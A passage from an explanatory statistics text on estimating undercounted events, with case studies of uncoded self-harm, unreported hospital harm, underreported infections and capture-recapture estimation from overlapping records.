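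Weighting could produce the published total even if no self-harm was hidden. After training, a weighted classifier's probabilities for the uncoded visits add up to roughly 249 times the total amount by which the coded visits' probabilities fall short of 100%. If the 83,113 coded visits fall short by an average of 7.3 percentage points, the probabilities for the uncoded visits add up to 83,113 × 0.073 × 249, or about 1.5 million. That average is plausible, since 76% of the coded visits scored at least 95% and 96% scored above 50%. The total therefore depends mainly on how hard the codes are to predict, and a better classifier would have produced a lower total.

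Kumar and colleagues tested the classifier by relabelling a random half of the coded visits as uncoded. It still picked out 95.1% of them. This shows that it can find visits that resemble coded ones, but not how many of the other visits it picks out are self-harm. Because the relabelled visits were chosen at random, they also resembled those left coded, whereas real coding seems to miss some kinds of visit more than others. Among visits that scored 95% or more, those with heroin poisoning, substance dependence, falls or vehicle accidents were less likely to have a code, while those with wrist wounds or recorded thoughts of self-harm were more likely to have one. Staff may overlook self-harm in people who use drugs, or more of the less often coded visits may be accidents, and claims data can't distinguish the two. The group nevertheless went on to use imputed self-harm as the outcome when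 comparing drugs for bipolar disorder, in *Using Machine Learning Imputed Outcomes to Assess Drug-Dependent Risk of Self-Harm*.

### Weighting the visits that clinicians read

The claims study also included a small manual check. The researchers divided the visits into four groups by whether a visit had a self-harm code and whether the classifier had flagged it with a probability above 50%. Three clinicians then classified 50 random visits from each group without seeing the self-harm codes or the probabilities. They had no notes, so they judged from the other codes, looking for poisonings and for open wounds to the wrist, forearm, neck or torso. Their joint classification agreed with the classifier on 167 of the 200 visits (83.5%).

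That figure gives equal weight to a group of 3,231 visits and a group of almost 20 million. To estimate the number of events among all visits, each finding has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose that record i has a known probability π_i of entering the sample, and let y_i be 1 if a reader finds an event in it and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of events is

T = Σ y_i / π_i, over the records in the sample

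This is inverse-probability weighting. A record with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 records. Over many samples, record i is selected a fraction π_i of the time. It adds y_i / π_i to T when selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds y_i. The average of T is therefore the true number of events.

This argument doesn't depend on the reporting propensity. Staff could record every overdose and no cuttings, and the average of T would stay the same, because the researcher alone sets the selection probabilities. However, every record must have some chance of being selected for the audit sample, and the readers must be able to recognise an event.

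The table applies the formula to the 200 visits. It is an illustration based on the published figures, not part of the study.

| Group | Visits | Weight of each visit read | Self-harm found in 50 | Estimated self-harm visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded, flagged | 79,882 | 1,598 | 46 | 73,500 |
| Coded, not flagged | 3,231 | 65 | 6 | 400 |
| Uncoded, flagged | 762,381 | 15,248 | 27 | 411,700 |
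| Uncoded, not flagged | 19,937,750 | 398,755 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20,783,244 | | 79 | 485,600 |

The estimate is less than a third of the published total, with about five hidden visits for each coded one instead of 18. Weighting also raises the share of coded visits that involved self-harm. The clinicians found self-harm in 52 of the 100 coded visits they read, but nearly all the doubtful ones came from the small unflagged group, so the weighted share is 89%.

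The check is weakest for uncoded, unflagged visits. The clinicians found no self-harm in the 50 they read, but the true share could still be as high as about 6%, or almost 1.2 million visits. So the check can't rule out the published total. A single case among the 50 would have raised the estimate by 398,755. To bring the upper limit down to 100,000, the clinicians would have had to read about 600 of these charts without finding any self-harm.

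### Fifty-eight more events in the notes

Simon and colleagues (2020) studied patients from a suicide-prevention trial in four health systems, all of whom had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. The researchers followed the patients' records for 18 months and looked for injuries and poisonings that had no self-harm code. Some were coded as accidental or of undetermined intent, and others had no intent code.

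A panel first chose which diagnosis codes to search. It kept 43 of 50 codes for undetermined intent, 26 of 94 for accidents, and 46 of 3,702 for injuries with no recorded intent. From that last group, it kept codes for injuries such as cuts to the wrist and forearm, and left out those for injuries such as unspecified head injuries, back strains and ankle sprains.

Staff then copied any text about intent from notes written within 14 days of each event. They found text for 508 events. Three raters judged each event and stated their confidence, and the main results include only events for which their combined confidence was high enough.

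| Recorded intent | Events with a confident rating | Documented self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Accidental | 152 | 8 (5%) |
| None | 275 | 41 (15%) |

About 550 events already had a self-harm code, so adding the 58 self-harm events raises the total by about 10%. If the events without adequate text were self-harm at the same rates, the increase would be 12%.

Some notes don't make clear whether an event was a suicide attempt. One patient had taken his father's car to go gambling and drinking, and crashed it. He didn't remember the drive and told staff he didn't know whether he had been attempting suicide. The raters had to answer yes or no, and all three chose no with low confidence, so the main results leave this event out.

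In their 2022 follow-up in seven health systems, Simon and colleagues also read the notes for events that had a self-harm code. They found documented self-harm in 254 of 285 (89.1%). The other 31 may not all be coding errors, since notes can leave out the intent. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* reports a similar result for emergency visits in Colorado, Maryland and Massachusetts, where reviewers confirmed at least 90% of coded visits. Among events without a self-harm code, Simon and colleagues found documented self-harm in 24 of 85 with undetermined intent (28.2%) and 48 of 438 with no recorded intent (11.0%), as well as in the 7.9% of accidents mentioned earlier.

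False positives and missed events can cancel out, so a total can be about right even when many of the individual records are wrong. If 89.1% of the 550 coded events in the 2020 study were real, then 490 were real, and adding the 58 missed events gives 548 documented events. That is almost the same as the number of codes, even though about one code in nine was wrong and about one event in nine was missed. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines figures from two studies.

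### Why the two answers differ

The gap between the studies can be split into steps. The middle two rows of this table are illustrative calculations.

| Basis of the estimate | Hidden self-harm per coded event |
|---|---|
| Claims study, sum of the probabilities | 18 |
| Claims study, clinicians' findings with weights | 5 |
| Claims study, flagged visits at the rate found in notes | 1.1 |
| Notes of high-risk patients (2020) | 0.1 |

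Clinicians in the claims study saw only codes and judged that 27 of 50 flagged but uncoded visits (54%) were self-harm. Raters in the 2022 study read the notes and found self-harm in 96 of 825 uncoded injuries and poisonings (11.6%). If 11.6% of the 762,381 flagged visits were self-harm, that would be about 89,000 visits, roughly as many as were coded as self-harm. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients and coding rules. People who see only the codes are likely to overcount, because a poisoning code looks much the same whether or not the poisoning was intentional.

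A change in coding rules probably explains a large part of the remaining tenfold difference. The United States replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10 on October 1, 2015. Under ICD-9, staff had to add a separate code for the cause of an injury, and how often they did so varied widely between health systems. ICD-10 includes the intent in every poisoning code and some injury codes. All but the last 15 months of the claims data come from the ICD-9 period, while Simon and colleagues reviewed ICD-10 codes.

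Among people with recent mental health treatment, the notes clearly documented self-harm in about 80% of the injuries and poisonings coded under ICD-9 as being of undetermined intent. After the switch to ICD-10, the number of undetermined codes fell sharply and the number of self-harm codes rose. Simon and colleagues suggest that ICD-10 led staff to code more of these events as self-harm. Patients had no reason to harm themselves more often in the month of the switch, so the reporting propensity must have jumped. The researchers warn that any comparison of self-harm rates across the switch would be seriously flawed.

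The patients also differed. Simon and colleagues expect that a smaller share of injuries without a self-harm code would be self-harm in the general population, because their patients had more than ten times the usual risk. But the codes could still miss a larger share of self-harm in the general population, because doctors may be more likely to ask about intent when a patient has already reported suicidal thoughts. Consistent with this, the claims study found that visits with recorded thoughts of self-harm were more likely to have a self-harm code.

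The choice of codes to search also lowers the estimate. Injuries under the 3,656 excluded codes had no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these codes covered 10,000 injuries and one in 200 was self-harm. The panel's choice to exclude them would be sensible, since a reader would have to read about 200 charts to find one case, but the review would have missed 50 events, nearly as many as it found. A small random sample of the excluded injuries would have given some idea of how many were missed.

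How a study defines one event matters less here. The claims study counted visits, the veterans study by Kumar and colleagues counted people, and Simon and colleagues reviewed injuries only up to a patient's first self-harm code. A single overdose can produce several coded visits. *Do health records data accurately identify repeat self-harm after emergency department visits?* (2025) reviewed the notes on 121 cases in which a second self-harm code followed an emergency visit within 91 days. Only 50 (41%) were new events. The share that were new was 3% for codes from the next day, 50% for days two to seven, and 100% after that. The claims study merged visits up to a day apart, which removes most of the double counting. The rest would inflate coded and hidden visits alike, so the ratio wouldn't change much.

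For recent records in large health systems, the notes are much better evidence than the claims, and they suggest that few documented self-harm events lack a code. But they can't show how much self-harm goes undocumented. The claims study found hundreds of thousands of uncoded visits that resemble coded ones, but someone would have to read the notes from a sample of those visits to estimate how many were for self-harm.

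### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Audits of hospital incident reports come closer to the ideal design because they start from a random sample of patients. Hospitals ask their staff to report any harm that patients suffer from medical care. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, tested how much of this harm staff report. The auditors randomly selected 785 of the 999,645 patients who left a hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. They then excluded five patients whose hospitals were under investigation.

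The auditors looked for harm in the charts without using the incident reports. Nurses screened the charts with a trigger tool, a checklist of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote. Cases were also flagged if they had a billing code for a condition that arose in the hospital or a readmission within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harmful events, which ranged from temporary harm that needed treatment to permanent disability and death.

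After identifying these events, the auditors asked the hospitals which ones were in their incident reporting systems. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had recorded 40 of them, or 13.7% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.4%). Every patient had the same chance of selection, so weighting doesn't change this percentage, but it is needed to estimate the total. Each patient in the sample represents about 1,273 Medicare patients discharged that month, so the 302 events in the sample imply roughly 385,000 overall (an illustrative calculation).

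Reporting was very uneven, as this selection of event types shows.

| Type of event | Found in charts | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or changed mental state from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding from medication | 15 | 2 |
| Fluid overload from an intravenous drip | 24 | 0 |

A mixture model trained on the reported events might have missed every case of fluid overload, but the audit counted them.

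The auditors also found no sign that staff reported serious harm more often. The capture fraction was 12.9% for the more serious events and 14.2% for temporary harm. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, so an analyst could not have relied on the reports to cover even the worst cases.

Administrators attributed the gap mainly to what staff regard as harm. They judged that staff probably hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that staff had got used to it. Staff usually report events like another 25% but hadn't reported these, and the administrators suspected that they were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. The auditors interviewed administrators from 34 hospitals, none of which had a list of events that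 staff must report.

The capture fraction therefore depends heavily on the definition of an event, and a random sample can't show which definition is right. If we count only the captured events and those of a commonly reported kind, the denominator shrinks to 38% of the events the physicians found, and the capture fraction rises from 14% to about 36% (13.7 / 38.2).

The audit can err in both directions. The physicians never saw a case if the harmful event left none of the clues in the chart, so the true number of events is probably higher than 302. But the auditors asked about events two years after they happened, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over, which would make the capture fraction look too low.

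The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) found that 25% of Medicare patients had suffered harm. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the auditors asked the hospitals about 299 events, and the hospitals gave answers about 266. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of these, and that the auditors couldn't tell for another 16%. Hospitals had definitely captured 94 events, or 35% of the 266, so the capture fraction is between 35% and 51%, depending on the unclear cases.

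This is much higher than 14%, but the two audits didn't measure quite the same thing. The later one covered "other surveillance systems" as well as incident reports. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff filing more reports. The reasons for missed events had hardly changed. In 46% of them staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, and in 18% it wasn't standard practice to record it. The hospitals also answered in 2023, five years after the events, so gaps in their records may have affected the result more than in the first audit.

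Hospitals don't always report captured events to outside agencies, even when they are required to. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). One hospital didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the auditors' physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission. Nursing homes also failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, and home health agencies failed to report over half, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's audits.

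These audits can use small samples because harm is common in hospitals. About a quarter of the patients were harmed, so fewer than 800 charts yielded 302 events. If an event occurred in one record in 10,000, as may be the case in an AI developer's logs, a random sample of 800 would probably contain none, and finding 30 would require reading about 300,000 records. A classifier can reduce the work by picking out records for closer reading. Even a poor classifier leaves the estimate unbiased, as long as the readers also sample the records it didn't flag and weight all their findings to account for the sampling. But rare events among the unflagged records can still make the estimate very uncertain, as the 50 unflagged claims visits showed.

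## Undercounted infections, estimated from case counts alone

Chart reviews can't find infections in people who never saw a doctor, and for many diseases the only data are weekly counts of reported cases. A single count can't show how many cases are missing, but a series also shows how much the counts vary and how closely each one resembles the one before. Several groups of statisticians have used these patterns to estimate missing cases from counts alone. To do this, they have to assume something about how true cases develop over time. They also assume stable reporting, which means that the probability that a case is reported stays constant or changes in a way the model describes.

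### A hidden series behind the reported one

In 2016 Amanda Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues published a model of this kind and applied it to weekly diagnoses of human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection, in the Spanish province of Girona from 2010 to 2014. Fernández Fontelo (2018), in *New models of count data with applications*, her doctoral thesis, sets it out in two equations. The first describes X_n, the true number of cases in week n:

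X_n = a ∘ X_(n−1) + W_n

The symbol ∘ stands for thinning, which means that each of last week's cases has probability a of carrying over into this week's count, independently of the others. The number of additional cases, W_n, follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The average true number of cases per week is then λ = m / (1 − a).

The second equation describes Y_n, the number of reported cases:

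Y_n = X_n with probability 1 − ω

Y_n = q ∘ X_n with probability ω

In a share ω of weeks, each case enters the records with probability q. In the other weeks, every case enters.

For Girona the estimates were a = 0.52, m = 1.62, ω = 0.92 and q = 0.33. So reporting was complete in about 8% of weeks, or roughly 20 of the 260, and the records included a third of cases in the rest. The estimated true average was 3.36 cases a week and the reported average was 1.27, a capture fraction of 38%.

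Part of the evidence for these numbers is how much the counts vary. If the model is right, reported cases average 3.4 in the complete weeks and 1.1 in the others, so high counts occur more often than they would under a single Poisson distribution. The model assumes that every case is reported in the complete weeks. If only half were reported in those weeks, the true average would be 6.7, but the reported counts would vary in the same way. A real cluster of infections could also produce a few high counts.

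The rest of the evidence comes from the correlation between weeks. In the true series, counts k weeks apart have a correlation of a^k. If every week is thinned with the same probability q, the correlation between reported counts is q × a^k, so underreporting lowers all the correlations by the same factor but doesn't change how quickly they fade. This table uses the Girona estimates and, for simplicity, ignores the complete weeks.

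| Weeks apart | Correlation of true counts | Correlation of reported counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

An analyst who sees only the last column can recover q by squaring the first correlation and dividing by the second, since (qa)² / (qa²) = q. But with 260 weeks of data, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 0.09 in the second row is hard to distinguish from zero, and a small error in that value would change the estimate of q a lot.

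### Why the model needs some complete weeks

The 95% interval for ω runs from 0.78 to 1.07. ω can't exceed 1, but it could equal 1, which would mean that no week's count was complete. The estimate would then depend entirely on the correlations, and Johannes Bracher's *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* proves that they aren't enough to determine it.

Suppose the records caught every case, but cases carry over for longer than one week. Each case has a 0.17 probability of carrying over to the next week's count, 0.06 to the count two weeks later, 0.02 to the count three weeks later and 0.01 to the count four weeks later, and an average of 0.82 additional cases arrive each week. This model gives each possible series of reports the same probability as a model with one-week carry-over and 33% reporting does. They match because a chain of cases in the second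 model can go unrecorded in a middle week, and someone who sees only the records then can't tell two one-week carry-overs from a single two-week carry-over.

Bracher shows that any reporting propensity between 33% and 100% fits the data equally well, each with its own pattern of carry-over. For Girona, the true average could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.4 cases a week. Knowledge of the disease could narrow the range, but here it counts against the original model, because HPV lesions usually take two to three months to develop and a one-week carry-over isn't especially plausible.

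*New statistical model for misreported data* (2021) reanalysed the Girona series and proposed a test for underreporting. If a fully reported series has one-week carry-over, the logarithms of its correlations lie on a straight line that passes through zero at a lag of zero weeks. In Girona the line missed zero (p = 0.0014), which the paper interprets as evidence of underreporting. But the line can also miss zero in a fully reported series if a random shock in one week directly affects the next. The paper compared the fit of four such structures using the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and the values ranged only from 299.31 to 300.49. Statisticians usually treat differences of less than 2 as negligible, so the data barely favour the structure that the test requires.

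An analyst could solve the problem by measuring the true average from weeks in which every case was recorded, but would have to know which weeks those were. The thesis also applies the model to botulism in Canada from 1970 to 2013. The estimates imply that the authorities recorded every case in about a third of the years and 32% of cases in the others. It is hard to see why reporting would switch back and forth between those two levels.

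### COVID-19 in Spain and British Columbia

Fernández-Fontelo, Moriña and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the real burden of disease under a pandemic situation*, adapted the model to daily COVID-19 cases in Spain from spring 2020. In their version, the average number of additional cases follows the curve of a simple epidemic, and q can drift over time and vary by day of the week. They kept the share of incomplete days, ω, constant because the model often failed to converge when both q and ω could change.

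In the northern region of Cantabria, the authorities confirmed 2,788 cases between March 5 and May 20. The model estimated that there were 6,074, which gives a capture fraction of 46%. The capture fraction was 43% in Galicia and 66% in Andalusia.

The researchers expected reporting to improve as testing expanded, but the model's estimates show it getting worse in almost every region. In the published formula for Cantabria, q falls from about 59% at the start to 24% at the end, leaving out the weekly cycle. The researchers suggest that changes in testing protocols and data collection may explain the decline. The model's structure may also contribute. Cantabria's estimated carry-over is 0.965, so even with no additional cases, true cases can fall by only about 3.5% a day. If a lockdown made infections fall faster than that, the rest of the drop could only appear in the model as worse reporting.

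A national survey provides an independent check on the model. It tested 63,564 people for antibodies, which reveal past infections even if no one reported them. The survey implies about 18,600 infections in Cantabria (12,200 to 27,300), three times the model's estimate. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues state that their model can estimate only missed cases that resemble the reported ones, and that it leaves out infections without symptoms.

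Symptoms probably don't explain the whole gap, though. *Underreporting of Cases in the COVID-19 Outbreak of Borriana (Spain)* describes a town where antibody tests identified 468 people who had been ill with COVID-19 in March 2020. The public health register contained 36 of them (7.7%). People who had received no medical care, had been ill only briefly or had no chronic illness were more likely to be missing. Borriana is in a different region and its outbreak came early, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows that a register can miss most symptomatic cases.

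Parker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of COVID-19 in the Northern Health Authority region of British Columbia*, used weekly recoveries and deaths as well as cases. Their model tracks the number of people currently infected. Each week some recover or die, others infect new people, and a few infections arrive from outside. The model assumes that unreported patients recover at the same rate as reported ones, so data on reported patients can be used to estimate recoveries among the unreported. The probability that an infection is reported varies with the number of tests.

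Over 30 weeks, the estimated share of cases that went unreported ranged from 60% to 84%. For May 2020, the model estimated the true number of cases at 3.7 to 8.8 times the reported number. An antibody survey in another part of the province, the lower mainland, had estimated 2.25 to 20.5 times. The two estimates agree, but the survey's range is so wide, equivalent to 5% to 44% of cases being reported, that most models would have agreed with it.

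The model failed when Parker and colleagues used only the first eight weeks of data. As they raised the program's upper limit on the number of cases, the estimated number at the start grew without bound and the reporting propensity fell towards zero. The short series evidently determined little more than the product of the two. With the full series, the program estimated zero infections during five summer weeks when no new cases were reported, because it divides reported cases by the propensity. The researchers consider this unlikely, since there was too little testing to find a small number of cases.

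### Separate causes for events and for reporting

The Pogit model uses outside variables instead of correlations over time. One set of variables, x, predicts the true number of events λ, and another set, w, predicts the reporting propensity p:

log λ = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

Reported counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean λp. The logarithm keeps λ positive, and the second formula keeps p between 0 and 1.

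In the Brazilian tuberculosis study by Stoner and colleagues, x describes social conditions and w is the share of patients who start treatment within a day. Suppose two regions have similar social conditions, but one starts treatment later and reports fewer cases per person. The model attributes the difference to reporting. This is correct only if treatment speed has no connection of its own with the true number of cases. Untreated patients stay infectious for longer, so slow treatment could also lead to more tuberculosis, and the model's estimate of how much reporting differs between regions would be wrong. Stoner and colleagues warn that fitting the model can't show which equation a variable belongs in, so the analyst has to decide.

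The choice matters because the two equations can be swapped. Brennan and colleagues cite a proof that replacing p with 1 − p and λ with λp / (1 − p) leaves every expected count unchanged. Here is an invented example with three regions.

| Treatment | Reported cases | Explanation A: true cases × propensity | Explanation B: true cases × propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 100 × 20% | 25 × 80% |
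| Medium | 50 | 100 × 50% | 100 × 50% |
| Fast | 80 | 100 × 80% | 400 × 20% |

In explanation A, all regions have the same number of cases, and regions with faster treatment report a larger share of them. In explanation B, regions with faster treatment have far more cases but report a smaller share of them. An analyst can't tell which explanation is right from data on reported cases, however much there is. The analyst can rule out B by establishing that treatment speed has no effect on the number of cases, or by knowing that regions with faster treatment report a larger share of their cases.

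Even then, the estimate may be too uncertain to be useful. For a model with one variable in each equation, Brennan and colleagues prove that the standard error of the reporting effect, b₁, is at least b₁ × √(2 / N), where N is the expected total number of true events. This minimum grows in proportion to the effect, so the minimum relative error is the same for strong and weak effects. Halving it takes four times as many events. Brennan and colleagues propose adding expert knowledge to the model, for example by requiring that reporting can only increase with a certain variable.

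None of this determines the overall level, which depends on b₀. Some earlier studies set that level by including a few places with complete reporting (p = 1), whereas Stoner and colleagues used outside estimates.

*Cumulated burden of Covid-19 in Spain from a Bayesian perspective* (Moriña, Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues, 2020) applied the Brazilian model to COVID-19. It used temperature and lockdown measures to predict infections, and the numbers of two kinds of test to predict reporting. Its national estimate up to June 1, 2020 was within about 3% of the antibody survey's, but its regional estimates were often far off.

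| Region | Reported | Model | Antibody survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 141,312 | 938,391 | 759,627 |
| Andalusia | 32,878 | 142,294 | 244,013 |
| Cantabria | 4,620 | 34,282 | 18,594 |
| La Rioja | 7,956 | 34,389 | 12,355 |
| All 15 regions | 518,664 | 2,425,930 | 2,350,324 |

The model's 95% interval overlaps with the survey's in 10 of the 15 regions. It estimated nearly three times as many infections in La Rioja as the survey did, and little more than half as many in Andalusia. These errors largely cancel in the national total. For Cantabria, the thinned model gave 6,074 cases and this one gives 34,282, although largely the same people built both. Moriña and colleagues point out that some regions included infections without symptoms, while others reported only cases that needed medical attention. Health services also test more where there are more infections, so the number of tests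 probably doesn't belong only in the reporting equation.

The dataset may contain every case twice. All 15 regional totals of reported cases are even numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 33,000 times. If every case is duplicated, the survey implies a capture fraction of about 11% instead of 22%. With the same reporting rates, the corrected counts would give about 1.2 million infections, which would no longer agree with the survey.

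### What happens when reporting doubles

Suppose that 100 people catch an infection every week, and that a publicity campaign raises the reporting propensity from 20% to 40%. Reports then rise from 20 to 40 a week. The table shows what three analysts would conclude.

| Assumption | True cases before | True cases after |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity rose from 20% to 40% (correct) | 100 | 100 |
| Propensity stayed at 20% | 100 | 200 |
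| Reporting was complete after the campaign | 40 | 40 |

The second analyst could have measured the 20% perfectly before the campaign and still get the trend wrong. She assumes stable reporting and divides both counts by the same number, so a doubling of reports always becomes a doubling of events, even if the propensity to report has changed. The same applies to anyone who uses raw counts of AI incidents to measure a trend. The third analyst uses a model like the one for Girona, treats the higher level as complete, and gets the trend right but the number of cases wrong.

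In theory, the agency could detect the change from the correlation between successive reported counts. If cases carry over for one week with a = 0.5, this correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.20 when reporting doubles, but stays at 0.10 when true cases double. The agency would need nearly 400 weeks of data after the campaign to tell 0.20 from 0.10 with 95% confidence, and it would also have to be right about the one-week carry-over.

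Reporting propensities change in practice. If the World Health Organization's estimates for Brazil are right, the fall in tuberculosis detection from 2012 to 2013 would have lowered reports by about 8% even if the number of true cases had stayed the same. Stoner and colleagues' equations include random variation among regions and years, but no term for a national change from one year to the next.

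The problem is larger in a later study, *Estimated Covid-19 burden in Spain*, in which Moriña, Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues (2023) estimated that the authorities reported 51% of cases between February 2020 and February 2022. The estimate in their earlier study was 21%, and they explain that reporting was probably worse at the start of the pandemic. But they give each region a single q and a single ω for the whole two years, which amounts to assuming that reporting didn't change.

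The model also estimated no missing cases in four weeks around New Year 2022. The researchers suggest that a new variant may have caused more symptoms and so more reports. However, this kind of model tends to treat an unusually high count as complete, so a sudden wave of infections would produce the same estimate.

### Evidence that could reveal a change

Delays between an event and its report can show that reporting is getting slower or faster. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, model how many events occur in each period and how long they take to appear in the records. Their program fills in the expected number of reports that haven't arrived yet, re-estimates the event rate and the probability of each delay as if the data were complete, and then repeats both steps. The rate and the probabilities can vary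 with the date and the region, and the program uses decision trees or neural networks so that the analyst doesn't have to specify how.

This is one of the more flexible recent methods for handling reporting that changes over time, but it assumes that every event is reported within a fixed maximum delay. The probabilities of all the delays must add up to 1, which lets the method separate changes in events from changes in reporting. If some events never reach the records, the method estimates only those that eventually will. In the invented example, it would estimate that cases had doubled, provided the campaign didn't affect the delays.

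The date of a rule change can also help, as it did with the jump in US self-harm codes after October 2015. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* (Desta, Ota and colleagues, 2023) divided the first months of the pandemic into three periods with different testing criteria and made a separate estimate for each, instead of assuming one propensity throughout. Its estimate for the whole period was 18 infections per reported case with symptoms. Analysts can split the data this way only if they know when the change happened, which they can't pinpoint for a gradual rise in public attention.

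Researchers can also compare reported cases with events that almost always get recorded, such as deaths. If reported cases double while deaths stay flat, reporting has probably improved, though a milder variant or a vaccine would produce the same pattern. The US hospital audits found that staff missed serious harm about as often as minor harm, so severe events need their own audit before anyone can use them for this comparison.

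The most direct evidence is a measurement that doesn't depend on reporting, repeated over time. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant spread and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2026) combines antibody surveys with daily case counts to estimate how many infections went unreported during the Omicron wave in one Canadian province. An audit sample can serve the same purpose for events that leave traces in a chart or a log. In the invented example, an agency could find 50 true infections from before the campaign and 50 from after it, without using the reports, and then check how many it had on record. It would expect to have about 10 of the earlier infections and 20 of the later ones. That difference is slightly more than twice its standard error, so 50 infections in each period is close to the minimum needed to detect the change.

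## Work injuries and opioid dependence, estimated from overlapping lists

A second record of the same events can sometimes provide the independent measurement that a single series of counts lacks. If two agencies separately list the same kind of injury, and one has recorded 30% of the injuries on the other's list, it has probably recorded about 30% of all such injuries. This holds only if being on one list makes an injury neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

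### From two lists to a total

In this invented example, list A contains 200 events and list B contains 150, with 60 on both. B has 60 of A's 200 events, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all events, the total is 150 / 0.30 = 500. For lists of n₁ and n₂ events with m in common, the general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The two lists contain 290 different events (200 + 150 − 60), so 210 are on neither.

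| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 140 |
| Not on list A | 90 | x |

The estimate of 210 events on neither list assumes that the lists are independent. The odds ratio measures their dependence. The odds of being on A are 60 to 90 for events on B and 140 to x for events not on B, where x is the number of events on neither list. The odds ratio is therefore 60x / (140 × 90), which simplifies to x / 210. This means x is 210 times the odds ratio, which is 1 when the lists are independent.

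| Odds ratio | Events on neither list | Total | Capture fraction of both lists combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 395 | 73% |
| 1 | 210 | 500 | 58% |
| 4 | 840 | 1,130 | 26% |

All three rows have the same 60, 140 and 90 recorded events, so an analyst can't tell from the lists which row is right. The lists provide three counts, but the model has four unknowns: the total, the reporting propensities of the two lists, and the odds ratio. Longer lists would make the three counts more precise but wouldn't add a fourth count.

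The formula is also unreliable when the overlap is small. With lists of 20 and 15 events and 6 in common, it gives 50. By chance the overlap could easily have been 3 or 9, and the estimate would have been 100 or 33. The errors are larger upwards than downwards, so the estimates are too high on average, and with no overlap the formula gives infinity. Chapman's version removes most of this bias:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

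It gives 47 for an overlap of 6 and 83 for an overlap of 3. For the original lists it gives 497, with a 95% interval from about 417 to 576 that accounts only for chance variation. The total of 1,130 in the last row of the table is far above that interval.

### What has to be true of the lists

A French hospital study, *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, sets out the conditions for using two lists. The lists must be independent, cover the same closed population, use the same definition of a case and give all cases an equal chance of capture. The researchers must also match the records correctly. The invented lists show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

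A population is closed if both lists could have recorded any of its events. If A covers January to September and B covers April to December, events from the first and last three months can't be on both lists. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the researchers failed to match 12 of the 60 events on both lists, they would count 48 and estimate a total of 625. Differing definitions can also inflate the estimate. If 30 of B's records describe something that A would never list, the estimated total for events that fit both definitions is 200 × 120 / 60 = 400, not 500.

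When some events are more likely to be recorded than others, the estimate is usually too low. Suppose there are 500 events, of which 100 are severe, and each list independently records 80% of severe events and 10% of mild ones. Each list then has 120 events, with 68 in common, and the formula gives a total of 212. That implies 40 events are missing from both lists, when the true number is 328. The lists are independent within each severity group but look dependent when the groups are combined, because an event on one list is probably severe and therefore likely to be on the other. An analyst who knew the severity of each event could apply the formula to each group separately and get the correct totals of 100 severe and 400 mild events.

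Unequal chances of being recorded don't bias the estimate if they affect only one list. In the US hospital audits, for example, the auditors' random sample of patients served as the second list, so it didn't matter how selective the staff's reports were.

Researchers don't always check the assumptions behind capture-recapture. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine studies that used the method and lists no assumption checks for at least two of them.

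### Work injuries in six US states

The United States has two main records of nonfatal work injuries. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 165,000 private workplaces a year, and state workers' compensation systems keep files on injured workers who receive insurance payments. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) matched the two records for 1998 to 2001 in Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin.

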